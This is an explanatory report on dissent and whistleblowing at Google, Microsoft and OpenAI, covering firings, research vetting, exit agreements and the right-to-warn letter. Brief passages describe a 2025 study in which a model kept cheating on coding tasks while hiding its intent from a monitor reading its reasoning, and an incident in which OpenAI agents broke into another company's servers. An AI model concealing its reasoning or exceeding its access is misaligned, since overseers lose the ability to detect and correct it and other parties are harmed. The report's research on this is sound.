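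Within two days of Gebru's removal, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest. By 1 February 2021 it had just under 7,000 signatures, 2,695 of them from employees, according to *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). The Maven letter had drawn more employee signatures. On 16 December 2020 the Ethical AI team sent Sundar Pichai its own demands. Fortune (2020) reported that they included an offer to Gebru to return at a higher level, apologies from Dean and Kacholia, and a public commitment to academic integrity. The team also wanted Google to move Kacholia to another post.

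David Baker, a director who worked on user safety, resigned after 16 years. He wrote that Gebru's exit had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler", as quoted in The Tribune's *Two Google engineers resign over firing of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru*. Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, also resigned over her firing. Bengio left for Apple in April. He isn't known to have given the dismissals as his reason, so his departure can't be counted as a protest, but the team lost its main ally among senior managers.

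Google announced its response on the day it fired Mitchell. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), the company would tie part of vice presidents' pay to diversity goals, simplify its process for publishing research, hire more people to work on keeping staff, and handle sensitive departures differently. Dean apologised for a lack of sensitivity but not for the decision, and Google kept the findings of its inquiry secret. It had already put Marian Croak, a respected engineer who had not worked on AI ethics, in charge of its scattered responsible AI teams. Grant and Bass (2021) describe the appointment as an attempt to steady those teams after months of chaos.

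These were procedural changes. Google didn't take Gebru back or discipline anyone publicly, and Croak still reported to Dean. "I write an email asking for things, I get fired," Gebru said in The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021), complaining that Google then granted some of those things without holding anyone accountable. In February 2025 Google scrapped its targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups, according to HR Grapevine's *Google ends diversity hiring targets in latest DEI U-turn* (2025), which probably left the link between diversity and executives' pay with little meaning.

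### What happened to critical research

Google began tightening control over its researchers before it removed Gebru. From about June 2020, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying any of dozens of "sensitive topics", such as China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Dave and Dastin, two Reuters journalists, revealed the policy that December, using internal web pages and correspondence. They also compared drafts with the published papers, which is stronger evidence than researchers' recollections.

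One of the papers was about software that recommends content, such as YouTube's. The draft expressed "concerns" that such systems could spread disinformation and produce discriminatory results. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The published version says the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The researchers also removed every reference to Google's products.

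Another paper showed that people could get language models to reveal personal data from their training text. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote it, described the lawyers' edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021. The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and cut references to Google's technology and a finding about copyrighted text. Google replied that it had no objection to the subject and had corrected legal terms that the paper used inaccurately, according to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Correcting legal terms could explain why the lawyers removed a word such as "breach", but not why they changed "concerns", which is not a legal term.

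Google promised clearer rules after the protests and introduced a questionnaire to assess risk. Managers said most papers would need no extra vetting, but a memo from Dean also gave the legal department a permanent role in sensitive research. In one example of such control, the Ethical AI team spent months negotiating before it could start a study of whether self-driving cars from Waymo, a sister company, detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well. Waymo kept the right to decide whether the team could publish the results.

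These documents show that Google softened several papers and made review more demanding. They are weaker evidence of how much critical work it prevented. Three edited papers is a small number compared with the more than 200 on responsible AI that Google said it had published in a year, and both "Stochastic Parrots" and Carlini's paper appeared with their main arguments intact. The greater loss might be research that people never proposed because they expected trouble. Bender predicted such a chilling effect, and several researchers told reporters they feared closer policing, but this evidence is testimony from the first months.

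Two surveys of the wider field don't settle the matter, because neither compares Google's output before and after Gebru left. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that AI ethics stayed at 5% to 7% of accepted papers at the conferences it covered from 2020 to 2025, while AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Ethics research therefore did not collapse, though it could have shrunk at Google and grown at universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the company papers in its sample dealt with high-risk uses of AI after release, but the share of academic papers was only slightly higher, at 6%.

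There is better evidence that Google lost trust. Staff approval of Dean on diversity and inclusion fell by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%, in internal polling seen by Bloomberg. The conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes the case as part of a pattern across Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, in which ethics teams continue to exist but lose influence as competition grows. This account fits what happened to Gebru's team, but it rests on documents and public reports from four companies chosen because they face strong competition, so it can't show that competition was the cause.

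### Dismissing and sidelining protesters

A company can punish an organiser without firing them. In April 2019 two organisers of the previous year's walkout, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, wrote to colleagues that Google had retaliated against them. Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said that two months after the protest her manager told her she would lose half her team. Whittaker, who had also opposed Maven and the ethics council, said Google told her to give up her work at the AI Now Institute, a research centre she had co-founded, if she wanted to stay. Google denied any retaliation and said it often reorganised teams to suit the business. It restored Stapleton's role after she hired a lawyer, but both women left within months. Cases like these are hard to judge because companies do reorganise often and managers seldom record an intent to punish.

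Google had a much simpler case for firing employees after the sit-ins of April 2024. Protesters against the Nimbus contract occupied a common area in New York and the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine who refused to leave. Google said the protesters had blocked colleagues from working and made some feel threatened, and that it had confirmed each dismissed employee's involvement. The campaign replied that some of those fired had only watched or talked to the protesters, and dismissed workers complained to the federal labour board. Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

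Microsoft dismissed protesters several times in 2025. In April it fired Ibtihal Aboussad, who had interrupted an executive's speech at the company's anniversary event. Vaniya Agrawal, who interrupted a later session, had already given two weeks' notice, and Microsoft made her resignation effective immediately. In August it fired four more people over the camp at its headquarters and the occupation of Brad Smith's office, citing safety concerns and serious breaches of its policies.

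An employer can reasonably stop people from taking over an office, whatever their cause. But Microsoft had also fired two employees in October 2024 after they organised a lunchtime vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft said they had broken company policy, while the employees said they had followed the same procedures as other staff groups. Colleagues who hear about a case like this may decide that milder forms of protest are risky too.

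### Controlling what staff can discuss and find out

Google's staff organised their early protests largely through internal mailing lists and at weekly meetings where anyone could question executives. In August 2019 the company told employees to avoid heated political arguments at work. That November Pichai cut the meetings to one a month and limited them to business and strategy. He said that few people still watched every week and that some employees had been leaking what executives said. Both reasons were plausible, but staff lost a regular chance to confront executives in front of their colleagues.

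In May 2025, Microsoft employees found that the company's email system was delaying or blocking messages containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza". Microsoft said it wanted to reduce political emails sent to tens of thousands of people who had not asked for them. A company can fairly limit mass mailings on any subject, but a filter that targets one campaign's words is harder to defend as neutral.

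US law limits such restrictions. In September 2019, Google settled a case with the National Labor Relations Board by agreeing to confirm that employees may discuss workplace issues (Robertson, *Google will confirm that employees can discuss ‘workplace issues’*). It admitted no wrongdoing. The board's docket, *Google*, lists another charge of "coercive rules" from August 2024, which was settled the following March.

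Companies also keep contracts secret from their own staff, as Google did with Maven and with its classified Pentagon deal. The good reasons for keeping military operations and prices confidential don't fully explain why Google's staff could not know that a contract existed. The secrecy matters because a company can most easily satisfy a protest before it signs.

Employees who look for internal information also risk discipline or dismissal. In 2019 Google told staff that it could discipline them for opening documents they didn't need for their jobs. That November it fired four engineers who had been active in protests, including protests against its work for US Customs and Border Protection. The company said they had broken security policies, including by searching for other people's documents. Google had long given employees broad access to internal documents, which had helped the Maven and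 Dragonfly protests begin.

### Contracts that rule out giving way

A contract can prevent a company from ending a project, as the Project Nimbus contract does. When Google and Amazon won it in 2021, an Israeli finance ministry lawyer told reporters that the terms would stop them from closing the service because of a boycott.

A government that moves its records to a foreign company's computers needs to know that the records will stay available, so the demand was reasonable. But it also means that giving in to staff could do the company more harm, because a company that breaks a contract may face a lawsuit and lose the trust of other governments. Managers can then truthfully tell protesters that the company isn't free to do what they ask, although it chose to accept that limit.

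Microsoft had not given up this freedom by contract. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and that its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's conditions. Google and Amazon would have found it much harder to cut off Unit 8200 as Microsoft did, even with the same evidence and equally determined staff.

### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. They may jointly demand better pay, safer conditions or an end to harassment, and an employer may not fire them for it. The Act doesn't cover supervisors (people with real authority over other employees) or independent contractors. Gebru and Mitchell both managed staff, so they probably could not have relied on the Act, even though they had raised complaints about discrimination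 on behalf of colleagues.

Employees who protest over a product have weaker legal protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes, because the leaflets didn't mention their dispute over working conditions. In 1978 the Court accepted that employees may campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, but warned that at some point the link to their interests as employees becomes too weak for the law to protect the campaign. Engineers who refuse to build targeting software could argue that they object to their own duties. That argument is harder to make if they object only to what a customer will do with the software.

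| Form of protest | Protection | Authority or example |
|---|---|---|
| Organising a union | Clear | In May 2026 a labour board judge ordered Amazon to rehire a worker it had fired for this |
| Joint protest over harassment or pay | Clear | The Act's text covers it |
| Joint protest over a customer or a product's use | Uncertain | Google's 2019 dismissals, which ended in settlements |
| Mass messages about one's own quarrel with management | None, on the facts of one case | The labour board's May 2026 ruling for Apple |
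| Occupying the employer's premises | Generally none | A 1939 Supreme Court ruling on a sit-down strike |

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Rehire Man Fired for Union Activity, NLRB Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge also awarded back pay. In the Apple case, Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer’s Labor Law Charges* (2026) reports that a developer had sent colleagues mass emails and messages about her personal issues with managers. The law protects employees who raise a shared cause, so writing to a company mailing list isn't enough by itself to be protected.

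The dismissals at Google in late 2019 came closest to testing whether employees may protest against a contract on ethical grounds. On 2 December 2020, the day Gebru lost her job, the labour board accused Google of illegally dismissing workers who had helped organise protests. Fortune (2020) identifies the protests as the 2018 walkout and the 2019 campaign against Google's work for the border agency. The board later extended its case to five people. Google denied wrongdoing and settled privately with one of them, Laurence Berland, in July 2021, according to Fortune (2021).

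A trial of the remaining claims began that August. The judge ordered Google to hand over 1,507 documents about its work with consultants who advise companies on avoiding unions. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reported that the documents concerned "Project Vivian", a secret campaign against union organising that Google ran from 2018 to 2020. Google settled in March 2022 on undisclosed terms, so the judge never decided whether the law protected the protest against the border contract.

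The board's usual remedies are reinstatement and back pay, which cost a company of Google's size very little. The engineers waited more than two years for a settlement, and by then they were no longer organising their campaign. Kathryn Spiers, one of the five, told reporters that Google could fire anyone if it was willing to fight in court, and that "there is no real recourse" (quoted in Masmoudi, 2022).

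## The departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

Unlike Gebru and Mitchell, most of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 chose to go. Several said publicly that the company no longer took safety seriously enough. In May, both leaders of OpenAI's team for finding ways to control very powerful AI left, and the company then dissolved the team. One former employee said that nearly half of the people working on the risks of very powerful AI had left by August.

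### The Superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to work on superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, which the company thought could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. Developers mostly trained models to behave well by having people rate their answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that this would stop working once people could no longer judge the answers, and set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years.

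The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. The team wanted to use AI models to help people check other models' work, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught them. In its best-known experiment, from December 2023, a model about as capable as GPT-2 stood in for a human supervisor and labelled training examples for the far stronger GPT-4. The weaker model made many mistakes, but GPT-4 still learned to do language tasks about as well as GPT-3.5, and much better than the model that supervised it.

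Such experiments take a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was less than many readers assumed, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed 20 units by mid-2027, or five a year if spread evenly. Once the company was using 250 units a year, those five would be 2% of the total. The announcement was also unclear about who would get the computing power. OpenAI dedicated it in one sentence to the new team's effort and in another to the problem of superintelligence alignment, on which it expected "many teams" to work.

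Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that share. His six anonymous sources said that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. According to one, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, so OpenAI could have meant 5% a year or very little until the fourth year. It is hard to prove after ten months that a four-year promise was broken, but the refusals suggest that OpenAI was not prioritizing the team. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped coming to work. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

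In July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. Their letter, on the U.S. Senate's website, cites a news article about the resignations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would give 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research" over several years, NDTV reported. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* described the commitment as "up to" 20%, for safety work across the company's technology. This version is much easier to keep, because ordinary testing of ChatGPT could count towards it. Neither version defines its terms well enough for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has kept it.

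### Who left, and why

The first employees to leave were less well known than Sutskever and Leike. William Saunders, who worked on Superalignment, resigned in February 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, followed in April. That month OpenAI also fired two members of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. Fortune (2024) had already asked whether OpenAI's safety staff was "gradually being hollowed out" when Sutskever and Leike announced their departures on 14 May.

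Leike gave his reasons three days later. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

| Person | Departure | Reason given | What they did next |
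|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Resigned, February | Did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI" | Campaigned for regulation and protection for whistleblowers |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned, April | Had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders | Founded a group that forecasts AI progress |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Fired, April | OpenAI alleged a leak, which he disputed | Started an investment fund |
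| Ilya Sutskever | Resigned, May | A new project that mattered to him personally | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Resigned, May | OpenAI's priorities and his team's lack of computing power | Joined Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Resigned, August | Wanted to do more hands-on alignment research | Joined Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | Resigned, October | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish | Founded an institute for AI auditing |
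| Lilian Weng | Resigned, November | Wanted something new after almost seven years | Joined Thinking Machines Lab |

Only Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike clearly resigned over safety. Kokotajlo's objection is especially credible because he risked a large financial loss. The Decoder reports that he gave up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI.

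Sutskever, by contrast, predicted in his farewell post that OpenAI's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that can do most economically valuable work.) But six months earlier, Sutskever had tried to remove Altman for dishonesty. People leaving OpenAI at that time also risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised it, so a polite farewell is weak evidence of what they thought. Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, went further than politeness required by specifically denying that he was leaving because the company didn't support alignment research.

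Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless planning document with three outside researchers for comments, and had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal. The public cannot settle the dispute without seeing the document.

Brundage had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, and he thought neither was. He led a small AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI broke up when he left. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, later testified that it was particularly worried about a few companies controlling too much AI capability, Piedmont Exedra reported. Brundage left because he found OpenAI's limits on publishing too tight, thought he would be more credible as an independent voice, and felt he had finished much of what he had come to do. These mixed motives make his departure a borderline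 case of protest, although his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI was a serious warning.

### How much of the safety staff left

In May 2024, journalists could name seven or eight safety researchers who had recently left OpenAI. Kokotajlo gave a higher estimate in August, when he told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had once worked on AGI safety at the company remained.

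Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier and relied on his own knowledge and on friends who still worked there. He did not list names, and his total depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. The total excludes the many employees who made existing products safer, so OpenAI's safety staff as a whole shrank by a much smaller proportion, if it shrank at all.

One rough check supports him. At least seven of the twelve people who wrote the team's December 2023 paper on weak models supervising strong ones had left by the end of August 2024, including the two whom OpenAI had fired. People who write a prominent paper get more job offers than most, so these twelve may have been more likely to leave than their colleagues. Still, AI companies don't normally lose half of a research group within a year.

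Kokotajlo, who did not claim to know everyone's motives, said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and described people "individually giving up". Unlike the employees who threatened to leave together in November 2023, the safety researchers left one at a time over most of a year and made no joint demand that OpenAI could have met to keep them.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

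Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They also defended relying more on rigorous testing of models in development and less on theories about how to control future ones. This was reasonable, since researchers can measure whether a method works on a model that exists, and the Superalignment team's experiments also used existing models. But a company that studies only its next model may have no way to control a much more capable one when it arrives, and OpenAI had created the team to solve that problem.

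On 28 May 2024, two weeks after Leike and Sutskever resigned, OpenAI set up a board committee on safety and security. Altman was a member at first, so he helped oversee his own decisions. In September he left the committee, Zico Kolter became its chair, and it gained the power to delay model releases. OpenAI also agreed to give the US government's AI safety institute early access to its next model and dropped the exit agreements that had silenced former staff.

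OpenAI's main published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023, before the departures. It names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards OpenAI must have in place before releasing a model with those abilities. A revision in April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

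Except for the end of the exit agreements, these were procedural changes. The committee's power to delay a release could matter a good deal, but outsiders can seldom tell when a committee has used that power or when managers have changed a plan to avoid a delay. OpenAI did not bring back the Superalignment team. It also continued to launch products quickly, which was Leike's central complaint. The departures probably hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI was also facing critical press coverage and questions from Congress.

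### OpenAI's safety teams since then

The teams that followed did not last long either. In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that Achiam left OpenAI that July.

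Also in July 2026, Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems, and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counted this as the second such merger in under two years. Safety researchers who work closely with the people training a model can influence it earlier, but combining the teams means one executive must weigh the progress of research against reasons to slow it down.

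OpenAI fired three more safety researchers that autumn, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The company replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). As with Aschenbrenner, it did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge. The three researchers feared the case would make colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

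However, OpenAI had not stopped hiring people who cared about these risks. Korbak and Balesni were still working elsewhere in mid-2025. A company that loses its critics can hire new ones, but they need time to gain the standing that Sutskever and Leike had.

### Leaving or staying

The case for leaving rests on how little outsiders can see, since an AI company writes its own safety reports and decides what to leave out. When someone who has seen the unpublished work gives up a good job, and perhaps a fortune, to say that something is wrong, the public learns something the company would not have told it. The researcher J. Nathan Matias made this argument about David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches and resigned in October 2026. Matias (2026) called Robinson principled and pragmatic, and wrote that when such a person decides a problem is "too endemic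 to solve from the inside", others need to act. Lawfare argued in 2024 that observers could at first dismiss the fight over Altman as corporate politics, but that the safety researchers' departures made the loss of trust harder to ignore.

Researchers who stay can also be helping a project they think is dangerous. A respected safety researcher makes a company more attractive to recruits and more credible to regulators, even if its managers ignore that person's research. Kokotajlo thought he had probably done some good at OpenAI, but he regretted not leaving before the crisis of November 2023.

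Those who favour staying can reply that only insiders can test a model, or argue for delaying it, before its release. Insiders also affect what their colleagues regard as normal. Kokotajlo warned that the majority and its incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside an AI company, and every critic who leaves makes that majority larger. Leike seems to have seen the value of insiders too. He ended his resignation message by telling OpenAI's employees that they could change its culture and that he was counting on them.

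Some evidence supports this side. Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever had enough influence to win computing power for the Superalignment team, and that the team lost this influence when he stopped working. People who stayed also did useful research. Bowen Baker, one of the twelve authors, led a 2025 study in which one model read another's written reasoning and caught it cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised the model for thoughts about cheating, it often went on cheating but stopped writing down its intentions. This finding was an important warning for every AI developer, and the team needed access to OpenAI's own models to make it. Robinson led the writing of the Preparedness Framework's current version, so he had more direct influence on OpenAI's launches than anyone who had left in 2024. Even he eventually concluded that AI companies were not "nearly careful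 enough", as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported.

Leike took up much the same research at Anthropic, and several members of his old team followed him, so the field kept their skills. This may have done more for safety than another year of arguing about chips at OpenAI, but it has not solved the problem of controlling superintelligent systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said that the company had no concrete plan for doing so, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

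Former employees who joined the public debate had mixed results. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote in support of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, and said that OpenAI's objections to it did "not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed the bill the next month. Kokotajlo drew more attention in April 2025, when he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Brundage's institute promotes independent safety audits of AI companies, work he could hardly have led while employed by one.

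How much alarm a departure causes depends partly on things the leaver can't control. Leike's message drew 6.1 million views, while a similar one from Jacob Coxon in September 2026 passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because by then the public had turned against the industry's data centres. He adds that a message's reach doesn't make it more credible. In 2024 many experts also doubted the danger. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent AI researchers who thought AGI was still decades away, a view that is much harder to defend now.

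The choice also depends on a person's position. Someone who can still change a launch or secure resources gives up that influence by leaving, and might do better to threaten to resign first, ideally with colleagues. Leike had already spent months failing to get the computing power his team needed, so he had less to lose by leaving, and he could do the same work elsewhere. A junior researcher whose resignation would attract no attention has a weaker case for leaving in protest, but may still have a good moral reason to go.

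## Silence agreements, the right-to-warn letter and whistleblower law

The safety researchers who left OpenAI in early 2024 faced exit agreements that could cost them a lot of money if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms soon after the press exposed them in May 2024. But employees still had no clear right to warn anyone about a danger that involved no lawbreaking, and some began to campaign for that right.

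### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units that vested over time, meaning they gradually became the employee's own. Business Insider explains that people who join start-ups often accept a lower salary in return for equity that could later be worth millions. Departing employees therefore expected to keep their vested units.

According to OpenAI documents leaked to the news site Vox, departing employees with vested units had to sign a release of claims, which gives up the right to sue, within 60 days or lose the units. The agreement OpenAI gave them also barred them from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed, Vox's Kelsey Piper wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who signed and later broke the agreement could also lose the units.

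Some leavers had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox examined, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and work through a complicated contract. Companies usually pay severance in exchange for a leaver's silence, but OpenAI offered only what leavers already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take that away was "egregious and unusual".

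Suppose a researcher leaves with vested units worth $2 million and unvested units worth $1 million. She loses the unvested units either way. If she signs and keeps quiet, she keeps $2 million on paper. If she refuses to sign, she may speak freely, subject to the ordinary duty to protect company secrets, but can lose the whole $2 million. If she signs and gives a critical interview three years later, when the units have tripled in value, the interview could cost her $6 million. The threat therefore grew as OpenAI's equity rose in value. OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees without cancelling their units, because its documents let it stop them from selling, and a private company's equity is hard to turn into cash without the company's help.

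Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

### Exposure and withdrawal

Vox published its first article on 17 May 2024, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the clause one of the few things that had embarrassed him at OpenAI and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault.

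Vox published more documents on 22 May. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed a nondisparagement agreement. Altman had signed the April 2023 papers that set up the company holding staff equity and gave OpenAI wide powers to take that equity back. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that Altman probably did know. His signature is too weak to support that conclusion, because chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare, but it does show that he had the chance to know. Kwon had less excuse, since anyone who read his letter would have noticed the condition.

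OpenAI told Vox that it was contacting former employees who had signed its standard exit agreement, to confirm that it would not cancel their vested equity and to release them from their promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI reversed its position within about a week, but it gave up little, because it said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Press coverage forced the change, but the coverage depended on former employees who leaked the documents. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also mattered, because it left him free to describe the terms without breaking any promise.

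### The complaint to the SEC

Some insiders also took the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments in the United States, filing complaints in June 2024 and writing to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), from their lawyers at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, describes OpenAI's contracts as blocking staff from taking AI safety concerns to federal regulators.

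The seven-page letter covered more than the exit papers. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI NDAs Barred Staff from Airing Safety Risks, Say Whistleblowers* (2024), the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment agreements also made staff waive their right to whistleblower compensation and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. The waiver matters because the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, which can make up for a damaged career. The SEC also forbids companies to obstruct people from reporting to it. It could therefore punish OpenAI for the contracts without deciding whether OpenAI's models were dangerous, which it lacks the expertise to judge.

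OpenAI replied that it had already made "important changes" to its departure papers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*, and it denied trying to stop staff from going to regulators. The whistleblowers still wanted OpenAI penalized as a warning to other AI companies. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who has long championed whistleblowers, gave the letter to the press. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures. The SEC responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Insiders may now find the SEC less useful. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, says the SEC has since reduced its enforcement and paid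 lower awards, though it still gives priority to cases about AI.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, as did two of the seven who had left. The five who gave their names were Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of a frontier AI company to sign under his own name. Three of the field's best-known scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

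The signatories argued that AI companies know a good deal about their systems' dangers and the weakness of their safeguards, and have little duty to share it. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked each company to commit to four things:

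1. It would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
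4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth request is by far the hardest for a company to accept. Employees would decide for themselves that the other routes had failed, and they might be wrong or reveal details that help a competitor or an attacker. To address this objection, the signatories accepted that employees should release no more information than necessary and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public.

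OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its existing anonymous hotline and to the board's safety committee, which it had announced a week earlier, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for ‘right to warn’* noted. Google declined to comment to The New York Times. Neither company adopted the four commitments.

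### What the companies do now

OpenAI meets most of the first request because it has dropped both the ban on criticism and the threat to vested equity. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, that any nondisparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. Google promised not to enforce its own ban, but only after Sofia Liguori's disclosures in late 2026.

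Former employees who are free to criticise a company may still have to keep its secrets. A researcher can then call a launch reckless but cannot publish the test results that would prove it. This seems to be the remaining complaint at Google DeepMind. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that researchers there who are bound by nondisclosure agreements want to discuss AI's risks publicly.

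OpenAI has gone furthest on the second request. In October 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and in January 2026 it expanded the policy from three pages to 13. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff and contractors can report safety concerns through an "Integrity Line", anonymously if they wish. The compliance team consults experts and can pass a concern to senior managers or the board's safety committee, but the line does not lead to an independent organisation. OpenAI says it cannot see data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but employees cannot verify this, and the signatories had asked for verifiable anonymity.

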